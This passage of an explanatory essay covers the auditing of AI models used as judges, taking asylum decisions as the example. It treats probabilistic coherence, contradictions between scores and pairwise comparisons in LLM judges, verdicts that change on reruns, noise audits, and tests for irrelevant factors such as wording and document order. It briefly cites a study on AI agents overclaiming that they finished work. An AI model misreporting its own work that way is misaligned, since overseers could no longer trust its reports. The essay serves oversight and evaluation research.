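A model makes a mistake if it gives a 60% probability both to the militiamen having come and to their not having come, even if nobody can find out whether they came. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed why, using an argument that doesn't require knowing the facts.

Score each probability by its squared error, which is the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false. The totals for a claim and its negation are:

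| Probabilities for the claim and its negation | Total error if the claim is true | Total error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

The overseer therefore knows that 0.5 and 0.5 would have been more accurate, without knowing whether the claim is true.

A graph shows why this works. The horizontal axis is the probability of the claim, and the vertical axis is the probability of its negation. Perfect answers are at (1, 0) if the claim is true and at (0, 1) if it is false, and coherent answers lie on the straight line between those two points. The total error is the squared distance from the model's answers to the perfect ones. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), reduces the squared distance to each end. By Pythagoras' theorem, the reduction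 is the square of the distance moved, which is the 0.02 calculated above.

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total penalty however the facts turn out. They also proved that any alternative to a coherent set does worse in at least one possible outcome. Their theorem generalizes de Finetti's result for squared error. Dennis Lindley had already extended that result to many other ways of scoring, though in a form that is harder to interpret.

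An older argument for coherence is that incoherent people will accept bets that are certain to lose money. The trading measure of Paleka and colleagues is also based on this argument. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce argued for coherence from accuracy alone, so his argument also applies to a model that never bets.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many claims, and the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each.
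- The penalty changes smoothly, without jumps, as the probability changes. It is also "proper", meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they announce the probability they really believe. Squared error is proper, but absolute error is not. With absolute error, 0.6 and 0.6 would tie with 0.5 and 0.5, since both totals are 1 either way.
- Each claim is either true or false. If Tom's Sunday contract could be neither valid nor invalid, the chances of "valid" and "not valid" could reasonably add up to less than 100%.
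- The forecast doesn't affect the facts. A model's prediction that a company will default might break this assumption by scaring off lenders.

The basic theorem covers unconditional probabilities. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes an extension to conditional probabilities, such as the probability of B if A is true, which are penalized only when the condition holds.

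Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show which answer to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an example by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. A coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and someone assigns a probability of 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. The sensible correction is to lower tails to 0.3, but this would increase the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.98 if the coin landed tails. Every pair of answers that has a lower error however the coin lands changes the 0.7, the only number the evidence supported. An overseer who finds incoherent answers should therefore go back to the file and look for the unsupported one rather than replace them all with the nearest coherent set.

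The theorem also doesn't show that coherent models are more accurate than incoherent ones. If a claim is true, a model that gives it 0.9 and its negation 0.2 is incoherent but has a total squared error of only 0.05. A model that gives the claim 0.1 and its negation 0.9 is coherent but has a total squared error of 1.62.

Written opinions mostly contain findings, not probabilities, and the accuracy argument works less well for findings. Suppose a true finding scores 1, a false one scores −2 and no finding scores 0. A model that finds both that the militiamen came and that they did not scores −1, so it would have done better with neither finding. But in a lottery with four tickets and one winner, someone who concludes of each ticket that it will lose scores 3 − 2 = 1, although the four conclusions can't all be true. Similarly, a long opinion can contain many well-supported findings that are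 unlikely to all be correct. An overseer should treat two directly contradictory findings as a fault, but a small conflict spread across twenty findings may be reasonable.

### Coherent stories can be false

Philosophers also call a story coherent if each part makes the others more likely. Adjudicators rely on this kind of coherence when they believe an applicant because the parts of her story support one another.

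The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, sets out two long-standing objections to treating coherence as a sign of truth. The first is that claims can fit together without matching reality, and the second is that another set of claims that contradicts them may be equally coherent.

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from separate sources. The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose there is a 20% chance that militiamen raided the applicant's village in March, before two villagers say the raid happened. Each villager is twice as likely to say so if it happened as if it didn't. If the two are independent, each statement doubles the odds, raising them from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. If the second villager is only repeating the first, the chance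 is 33%. If neither villager is more likely to report a raid when it happened than when it didn't, the chance stays at 20%, however closely their statements match.

Agreement between the sections of one AI opinion adds little evidence that any of them is true, because the same model wrote them all from the same file, usually with the earlier sections in view.

Even with independent and partly reliable sources, it is hard to say how much coherence is worth. Researchers have proposed several measures for two claims, A and B. One is their overlap:

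P(A and B) ÷ P(A or B)

Tomoji Shogenji proposed another, which compares the chance that both are true with what it would be if they were unrelated:

P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

The measures can disagree. If two witnesses both name John as the culprit, and two others both say it was John, Paul or Mary, the overlap measure rates the two pairs as equally coherent, but Shogenji's measure gives the more specific pair a higher score.

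In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherent information is more credible when everything else is equal. An invented example shows how such a proof works. Two accounts each contain three claims, and a separate, independent source confirms each claim. The top half of the table gives the chances before the sources report, and the last two rows give the chance that the whole account is true afterward.

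| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 10% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 60% |
| All three false | 80% | 30% |
| Wholly true, if sources are 10 times likelier to confirm a true claim than a false one | 90% | 94% |
| Wholly true, if sources are twice as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one | 40% | 35% |

Good sources seldom make several mistakes at once, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is possible only in Account 1. Weak sources can easily make two mistakes, which counts against Account 2. A coherence measure based only on the claims' probabilities ranks the accounts the same way whether the sources are good or weak, so it must be wrong in one of those cases.

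Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He considered two witnesses who make the same claim, and varied how likely the claim was before they testified. If a coherence measure gives different scores for two of these starting probabilities, then for some probability that the witnesses are reliable, the claim ends up less likely in the case with the higher score.

These proofs show that exceptions exist, but coherence may still usually point toward the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, greater coherence usually went with greater probability. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide when we lack more direct evidence. Their argument is more useful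 to someone weighing an applicant's documents, which may come from separate sources, than to an overseer reading a single model's opinion.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

Developers often use LLM judges to grade other models' answers by scoring each answer or comparing two. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two methods agree on answers to 580 questions. They counted a conflict if the answer with the lower score won or tied the comparison, or if one of two answers with equal scores won. They also looked for sets of answers whose comparisons formed a cycle, or in which A tied with B and B tied with C but A and C did not tie. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the results differed.

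They then changed how they read the judges' output, without retraining the models. For scores, they used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For comparisons, they added the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie from both orders and chose the outcome with the highest total. The table gives the rates before and after this change.

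| Judge | Pairs where score and comparison conflict | Sets of four answers with a cycle or tie contradiction | Sets of five answers with a cycle or tie contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

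Some of the original conflicts were probably harmless. On a five-point scale, a judge may give two answers a 4 and still reasonably prefer one of them. Most of the contradictions among comparisons involved ties, and these can be harmless too. If a tie means "too close to call", A may tie with B and B with C even though A is clearly better than C.

The repair also improved the judges' coherence much more than their accuracy. For the largest Llama model, contradictions in sets of five fell by about 70%, but the share of comparisons that matched the human-checked answers rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. Fewer ties leave fewer chances for tie contradictions, so part of the gain in coherence would have occurred even if the judgments were no better.

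Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different things. GPT-4o's rate of 24.3% is for sets of five answers, and each set contains ten triples that could form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) counted cycles among three answers and reported a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, so even 15% is a poor result.

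Averages can also hide the worst cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. On its worst document, Mistral Small's preferences formed cycles in 30.4% of triples of summaries, more than random choice would produce on average.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its own comparisons most often of any judge, but only 78% of the time in the easy version and 42% in the hard one. Much stronger models have come out since.

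The researchers also calculated the smallest number of comparisons that a judge would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a correct ranking exists, at least that many comparisons are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, would have had to change an average of 1.1 of its 30 comparisons per question in the easy version and 4.1 in the hard one, so at least 14% of its hard comparisons were wrong. Nearly all of these changes were in pairs where its verdict depended on the order of the answers, and few were needed to remove cycles.

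Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were using different criteria for different pairs of answers, for instance preferring one answer for its accuracy and another for its clarity. They had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. This reduced the number of pairs with conflicting verdicts by 16% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking by 11%. An overseer could likewise have the asylum model state what makes an explanation plausible before it compares any.

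Contradictions are most common when the options are close in quality, according to work reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026). *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that these close comparisons often matter least for getting the overall ranking right, so a judge that is often inconsistent may still rank well. In an asylum case, however, the model has to choose between a grant and a refusal, and a small difference between two explanations of the delay could decide the outcome.

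## Whether like cases are decided alike

A model can judge each asylum file coherently and still refuse one applicant while granting asylum to another whose claim is just as good. An overseer can catch this only by comparing verdicts. The simplest way is to run the same file several times, because the cases are then indisputably alike. The overseer can also compare different files that are alike in every relevant respect, or pairs in which one claim is plainly stronger, but then someone must decide which differences matter.

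### What the overseer needs

To repeat a case, the overseer needs the saved input, a fresh conversation for each run and a record of the model's version and settings. If a model departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one departure is only 23% with five runs and 64% with 20. A study with more runs therefore finds more unstable cases, even if the models are equally consistent.

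Measuring the chance that two runs disagree avoids this problem. If a model grants a claim in a share p of runs, that chance is 2p(1 − p), or 42% for a model that grants the claim in 70% of runs. If the claim has a correct answer, that model is wrong in at least 30% of runs, whichever answer is correct.

Comparing different files takes legal judgment. H. L. A. Hart called the maxim "treat like cases alike" an empty form until someone settles which resemblances and differences are relevant. For asylum claims, the overseer could list the relevant features, such as who made the threats and whether the police would help, and cite a statute, precedent or policy for each. Lawyers who haven't seen the verdicts then pair files that match on those features. A second group looks for a difference that would justify opposite results in each pair, and the overseer keeps the pairs where they find none.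 If the lawyers knew the verdicts, they could nearly always find some difference to excuse a discrepancy.

It can be hard to classify two files as like or unlike when they contain the same facts but a good lawyer argues one and a poor lawyer the other. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of trials, depending on the judge. A judge ought to respond to a good point that only one lawyer noticed, but shouldn't reward the same point for being better written. An overseer who calls the two files alike has to make sure that they differ only in the writing.

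Small differences between cases can also add up to a large one. A five-week delay is much like a six-week delay, and six weeks is much like seven, but five weeks is not much like a year. If a longer delay can change the verdict, some pair of nearly identical cases must receive different verdicts. The overseer should therefore expect a few such splits near the boundary. Scores are more informative than verdicts there, because a small difference in the facts should produce only a small difference in the score.

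In an ordered pair, one file is at least as strong as the other in every relevant respect and stronger in at least one, so it must not get a worse decision. Such a pair can be made by adding evidence to a copy of a file, as long as the evidence helps on any reasonable reading. A police report that confirms the threats but dates them a month later than the applicant did might make a careful judge trust the applicant less. The question put to the model also matters, as it did with the bail records.

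Chance can also make a stronger claim appear to do worse. Suppose a model grants the original claim in 62 of 100 runs and the strengthened claim in 55. The seven-point drop is only about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. A drop of that size would need about 400 runs of each version to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking it seriously.

### Bias, noise and the back of the target

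The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, built a method for auditing organisations on comparisons like these. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* uses the example of teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if its shots scatter. Someone looking at the back of the target, where no bull's-eye is visible, can't tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place but can still see the scatter.

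Kahneman gives the definitions in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*: bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their variability. If noise is measured as the standard deviation of the errors, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a model values the same injury four times, twice at £11,000 and twice at £13,000, and the correct award is £10,000. The average is £2,000 too high (the bias), and each value is £1,000 from the average (the noise). In thousands of pounds, the mean squared error is (1 + 9 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5, which is the bias squared plus the noise squared, 2² + 1². If the correct award were £20,000, the bias would be −£8,000 and the mean squared error 65, but the noise would still be £1,000, because changing the correct award shifts every error equally. The overseer can therefore calculate the noise without knowing the correct award, and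 the total error can't be smaller than the noise.

Averaging many runs reduces noise but not bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, found that each model's scores were precise but biased in a direction particular to that model. It concluded that repeating the scoring "sharpens a biased estimate".

In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic cases to many of its professionals, who judge them independently, and measures how much their judgments vary. Kahneman and his co-authors ran one at an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, which was clearly a problem even without knowing the right premium.

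The variation comes in several forms, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates:

- Level noise is variation in judges' averages. One judge gives harsher sentences than another across the board.
- Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Two underwriters may charge the same on average but disagree about which customers are risky.
- Occasion noise is variation within one judge, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

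The auditor separates level noise, occasion noise and stable pattern noise by having several judges score the same files twice. Differences between the judges' averages show level noise, and differences between a judge's two scores for the same file show occasion noise. Disagreements that remain after allowing for both are stable pattern noise.

Running one model repeatedly measures only its occasion noise, the variation in its judgments of the same case from one run to the next. An agency that replaced hundreds of officials with a single model would eliminate the differences between officials. This would look like a great improvement in an audit, even if the model were too harsh on every applicant.

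### Refugee roulette

Officials who decide American asylum claims can differ widely in how often they grant them. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed decisions including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted no Chinese claims and others granted as many as 68%.

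They compared officials who worked in the same office and decided claims from the same country, rather than matching individual claims. The regional offices assigned claims to officers at random, so with enough claims, each officer's should be equally strong on average, even if no two are alike. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* notes that decisions vary because the merits of cases differ, but random assignment makes it unlikely that such differences explain a gap as wide as Miami's.

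Grant rates still don't show how often two judges would disagree about the same claim. Fischman points out in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* that two judges who each grant half of all claims might agree every time or never. If two judges have grant rates p and q, the share of claims on which they would disagree is at least the difference between p and q, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For the two Miami judges, the range is 83% to 93%, assuming their claims were equally strong.

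If every claim has one correct answer, as Dworkin argued, one of the two judges is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 41.5%. If the law permits either answer in some share u of claims, as Hart's view allows, the minimum falls to (83% − u) ÷ 2. Fischman plots this kind of trade-off as a curve, so readers can find the minimum error rate for any value of u they think plausible.

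Consistency can also fall when judging improves. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way. Appointing a third judge who is always right makes the court less consistent and more accurate.

Fischman can only estimate a range for how often judges would disagree, because each real claim goes to only one judge. An overseer can give the same file to several AI models, or to one model many times, and count the disagreements.

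### Asking a hard legal question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether three language models gave consistent answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They compared the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed from the bench after he settled a difficult child custody case with a coin toss. The questions came from 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each appeal into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers put every question to each model 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to zero. They counted a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers favoured a different party.

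| Model | Unstable questions | Answers agreeing with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was about four times as stable as GPT-4o but agreed with the courts no more often. The comparison therefore doesn't suggest that the more stable model was better at law, though the courts' rulings are a doubtful measure of correctness because the judges themselves had disagreed. The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature they couldn't lower, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14.

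Current models still contradict themselves. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked models whether public documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. The models could answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine". Each model received 70 prompts five times in a day through each of two online services. The table gives, for each service, the number of prompts on which at least one run differed.

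| Model | Verdict changed | Cited passages changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 and 10 | 11 and 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 and 10 | 23 and 28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 and 18 | 20 and 25 |

In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 judged a requirement satisfied on one run and not satisfied on the next, relying on different studies in the same document. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts throughout each day, but one or two of them, depending on the service, changed between the first day and the second. An overseer who tested it on only one day would have missed these changes.

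Much of the variation comes from how companies run their models. Their computers process many users' requests together, and the grouping affects how they round intermediate numbers. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word, which can then change everything the model writes afterward. Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4, on software that prevents this, and repeated runs of the same prompt always gave identical outputs, across 700 outputs in total. When that protection was off and several requests arrived at once, verdicts changed on 5 of the 70 prompts.

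Stability also depends on the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted leaving work unfinished, and it gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 91% of 774 items. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models each apply written rules to Korean customer-support conversations three times. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

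Such instability often disappears in averages. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four somewhat older models judge other models' answers ten times at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts on one benchmark, yet the same models came top in every run. On the items where its verdict ever changed, it flipped about 40% of the time. A developer who wants a ranking can tolerate this, but it matters to someone who gets only one verdict, such as an asylum applicant.

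### When the case could go either way

Verdicts that change when a judge is rerun tend to be on close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a specialised grading model five times, and every verdict that changed was on an item where the model's average probability was between 40% and 60%. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used a judge to compare two models of nearly equal ability and found that 21.2% of its results changed on an identical rerun, but none changed where one model clearly won.

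One could conclude that nothing is wrong with opposite answers. A legal expert who read pairs of them from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study found no unsound analysis, only different weightings of the arguments. In a free-speech case, for instance, the answers differed on whether a restriction was broader than necessary, which is a vague standard. If Hart is right about such cases, both answers may be acceptable, and a decision-maker who has run out of reasons can rationally choose at random, as Vermeule argued about agencies.

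A model's unstable answers are poor evidence that a case is balanced. If the questions caused the instability, different models should be unstable on the same ones. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, where about 11 or 12 would be expected by chance. Some of the low overlap may be because every question had already divided a court, so the set contained few easy cases that all the models would have answered consistently. Even so, most of the instability seems to have come from the individual models.

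Random verdicts can be unfair even when each one is defensible. Two applicants with equally balanced claims have a complaint if one is allowed to stay and the other is not, and neither opinion mentions that another run might have reached the opposite result. Fischman notes that some scholars think the unequal treatment is itself an injustice, while others see it only as a sign that one of the decisions didn't follow the law. The law professor Eric Posner objects to leaving such choices to a machine. He said in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that a person should toss the coin in a close case, "so we can argue about it". In his own experiments, AI models applied a complex set of legal rules with complete consistency, while human judges varied.

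Forcing a model to give identical outputs doesn't solve the problem. The applicant would get the same answer every time, but a trivial change in wording, such as a different comma, could reverse it. Taking a majority vote helps if the model leans one way. If it grants a claim in 70% of runs, the chance that two verdicts disagree falls from 42% to 27% when each verdict is the majority of five runs. If it grants the claim half the time, that chance stays at 50%.

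A better approach is to run each file several times and handle it differently if the decisions split. The agency could send split files to an official along with the best opinion on each side, or settle them by a rule announced in advance, such as giving the applicant the benefit of the doubt. Some inconsistency would remain, because officials disagree too. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky argued in response to *Refugee Roulette* that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

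### The judge who always refuses

A judge who refuses every claim is perfectly consistent, since repeated files and like files get the same verdict and a stronger claim never does worse than a weaker one. Less extreme habits can also make a judge more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 17 LLM judges, and the most repeatable on one benchmark, Qwen 3 8B, reversed 19% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing were swapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable but reversed only 3.5%.

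The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, rewards a judge for telling cases apart as well as for repeating verdicts. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed it as a measure of expertise for fields without correct answers:

CWS = variation between cases ÷ variation between repetitions of a case

Suppose two models each read four asylum files twice and score the strength of the claims from 0 to 10.

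| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 8 | 9, 9 |
| Model B | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 5 | 5, 5 |

Model A's average scores for the four files are 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 9, which average 6. The squared distances of these averages from 6 add up to 24.5. Doubling this, because each file has two scores, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of files, gives about 16.3, the variation between cases. The squared distances of the scores from their own file's average add up to 1. Dividing this by 4, because each file has one repeat, gives 0.25, the variation between repetitions. The index is 16.3 ÷ 0.25, or about 65.

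Model B's scores vary just as much between repetitions, so its denominator is also 0.25. But its file averages are 5.5, 5, 5.5 and 5, so the variation between cases is about 0.17 and the index is about 0.67. The two models are equally consistent, but only Model A distinguishes one claim from another. A model that scored every file 5 would have no variation of either kind, so its index would be undefined.

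A model that assigned scores at random would usually get an index around 1, but with so few files, luck can produce a much higher one. If the random scores follow a bell curve, the index will exceed 6.6 about one time in 20. The choice of files also matters, because obviously strong and hopeless claims are easy to tell apart and will raise any competent model's index. An overseer should compare models only on the same files and include enough difficult ones.

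Weiss and Shanteau regard a high index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. Researchers have tested the index on tasks with known answers. The formula does not account for why the scores differ. Suppose a third model scores each asylum claim by the number of letters in the applicant's surname. The four surnames have 3, 5, 8 and 10 letters. The model reads each file twice and makes one mistake, counting 11 letters instead of 10 in the last file. Its index is about 174, well over twice Model A's.

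## Whether irrelevant factors change the verdict

The model that scored asylum claims by the length of the applicant's surname had an excellent CWS index. An overseer could detect its reliance on surname length by changing only the surnames and rerunning the files. Most of the work in such a test is deciding which factors are irrelevant and ruling out chance.

The overseer has to list the irrelevant factors before seeing any results, citing a legal or professional standard for each. For asylum files, the list might include the order of the documents, the interviewer's name and the wording of the model's instructions. It can't include the applicant's nationality, because her claim depends on conditions in her country. Her name can be a problem too, because if the militiamen target one ethnic group, replacing it with a name that suggests another group also changes the danger she faces.

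Next, the overseer changes that factor and nothing else. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested factors such as a victim's virtue and a person's occupation or employer, keeping every other detail of the case constant. Liu also altered the cases, which came from earlier studies, so that models couldn't recall them from training data. A model that has read about an experiment may know which answer the researchers consider right. When an edit adds text, such as a sentence praising the applicant's lawyer, the comparison file should get a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place as a control.

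The overseer can run both the original and the altered version of every file, because a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier ones. Experimenters studying human judges usually assign the versions at random to different judges, since a judge would remember the file. The files should still be a random sample of those the model will handle, and the overseer should run the two versions in random order over the same few days. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that Carissa Chen put more than 800,000 queries to commercial models and found their answers inconsistent over time. An overseer who ran the originals in March and the altered files in June could mistake that drift for an effect of the alteration.

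### Subtracting the reruns

Suppose the overseer moves the doctor's letter from the front of each file to the back, and 14% of verdicts change. Rerunning identical files changes 9% of verdicts, so moving the letter accounts for the other 5 percentage points.

Those 5 points can hide a large effect. Say the model grants a particular claim with probability p when the letter is at the front and q when it is at the back. The chance that two runs disagree is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) if the versions differ. For identical reruns, averaged over the two versions, it is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

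(p − q)²

Moving the letter might have reversed the verdict in 5% of files and had no effect on the rest, or it might have shifted the chance of a grant by about 22 percentage points in every file, since 0.22² is roughly 0.05. An applicant whose chance falls from 60% to 38% has a serious complaint. To tell which happened, the overseer has to run each version of a file many times and compare the grant rates.

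Squaring also makes small effects very hard to see. A 10-point shift in every file would raise the flip rate by only one point.

### Which way the verdicts move

The flip rate also ignores direction. In this invented example, the overseer runs 1,000 files once in each version:

| Change to the file | Grant became refusal | Refusal became grant | Verdicts changed | Effect on grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
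| Doctor's letter moved to the back | 72 | 68 | 14% | Down 0.4 points |
| Lawyer's address changed from a large firm to a free clinic | 115 | 25 | 14% | Down 9 points |

If chance alone decided the direction of 140 changes, the two columns would usually differ by less than about 24. They differ by 4 for the letter, which is well within that range, and by 90 for the address, which is far outside it.

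Moving the letter adds noise, which the overseer can reduce by running each file in several orders and taking the majority verdict. Reruns won't remove the bias that the address produces, so the agency would have to hide the address from the model.

Changes in the verdict that cancel out overall can still be biased within a group. Moving the letter might hurt applicants with strong medical evidence and help those with weak evidence, so the overseer should also check a few groups chosen beforehand.

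Measuring the direction of a bias is safer than guessing it. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found models more consistent than human jurors but still biased, particularly against White defendants and in cases with multiple accusations. A defendant's race is irrelevant to guilt. The effect of multiple accusations is harder to classify, because several independent accusers may be real evidence, and whether responding to them is a bias depends on the legal standard.

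### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence that an irrelevant factor sways judges comes from parole hearings in Israel. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight judges. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After the judges took a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. Many readers concluded that the rulings depended on how recently the judge had eaten.

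But nobody had assigned prisoners to time slots at random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, and prisoners with lawyers won 35%. The order of the cases could therefore lower the success rate by up to 20 percentage points during a session even if hunger didn't affect the judges. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

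In 2016 Andreas Glöckner offered a further explanation. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with refusals. Glöckner's simulations suggested that such planning could produce part of the drop, so the original study had probably overestimated the effect of the breaks. Hunger may still have had some effect, but the records can't show how much.

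An overseer who studies a model's past verdicts can make the same mistake. If the records show more refusals for files that arrive in the evening, the reason may be that law firms upload their clients' files during office hours, while applicants without lawyers upload theirs after work. The overseer can find out by running the same files at both times of day. The parole board couldn't do this with its prisoners, because it would have remembered the first hearing.

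Controlled experiments show that procedure can affect a model's judgments. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), two models judged simplified criminal cases. The researchers varied the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and whether the model had to give a provisional view of guilt before its final one. Both changes affected GPT-4o's judgments and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2's. Prompts designed to reduce the effects helped only slightly and inconsistently.

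### Rewording the question

The wording of an overseer's instructions can be an irrelevant factor. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 LLM judges from six providers on 880 items. Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge answered each wording twice. The researchers measured how often a judge's answers agreed across the two wordings, then subtracted how often its two answers to the same wording agreed.

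Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The other three tasks asked for a choice between two answers. Agreement on the ratings still fell the most when the researchers collapsed the scale to two levels, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the difference. An overseer who has a model rate explanations for the five-week delay from 1 to 5 should therefore try several wordings before relying on the ratings.

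Subtracting a judge's disagreement with itself from its disagreement after rewording can make an erratic judge look less sensitive to rewording than it is. Rewording seemed to matter less when the researchers ran a judge inside an agent harness (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) than when they queried the same model directly. The judge agreed with itself much less often inside the harness, so rewording had less agreement to reduce. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions about a judge on any task where it agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. They also avoided counting models from one company as independent evidence, and two of the paper's four main claims no longer held under that rule.

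The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark because of mistakes that any overseer could make. In every comparison, the correct answer came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have looked perfect. One rewording also swapped the meanings of the answers, which made judges look unstable when they had answered both versions correctly.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also review similar studies. Yagubyan repeated each evaluation 50 times and found that switching between equivalent wordings changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. The majority verdict over 50 runs varies little by chance, so the wording probably caused most of those changes. However, the study covered only two judges from one provider. Shi and colleagues tested 12 judges on more than 100,000 comparisons and found that each consistently favored either the first or the second answer.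 This preference mattered most when the two answers were close in quality.

### Sympathy and the law

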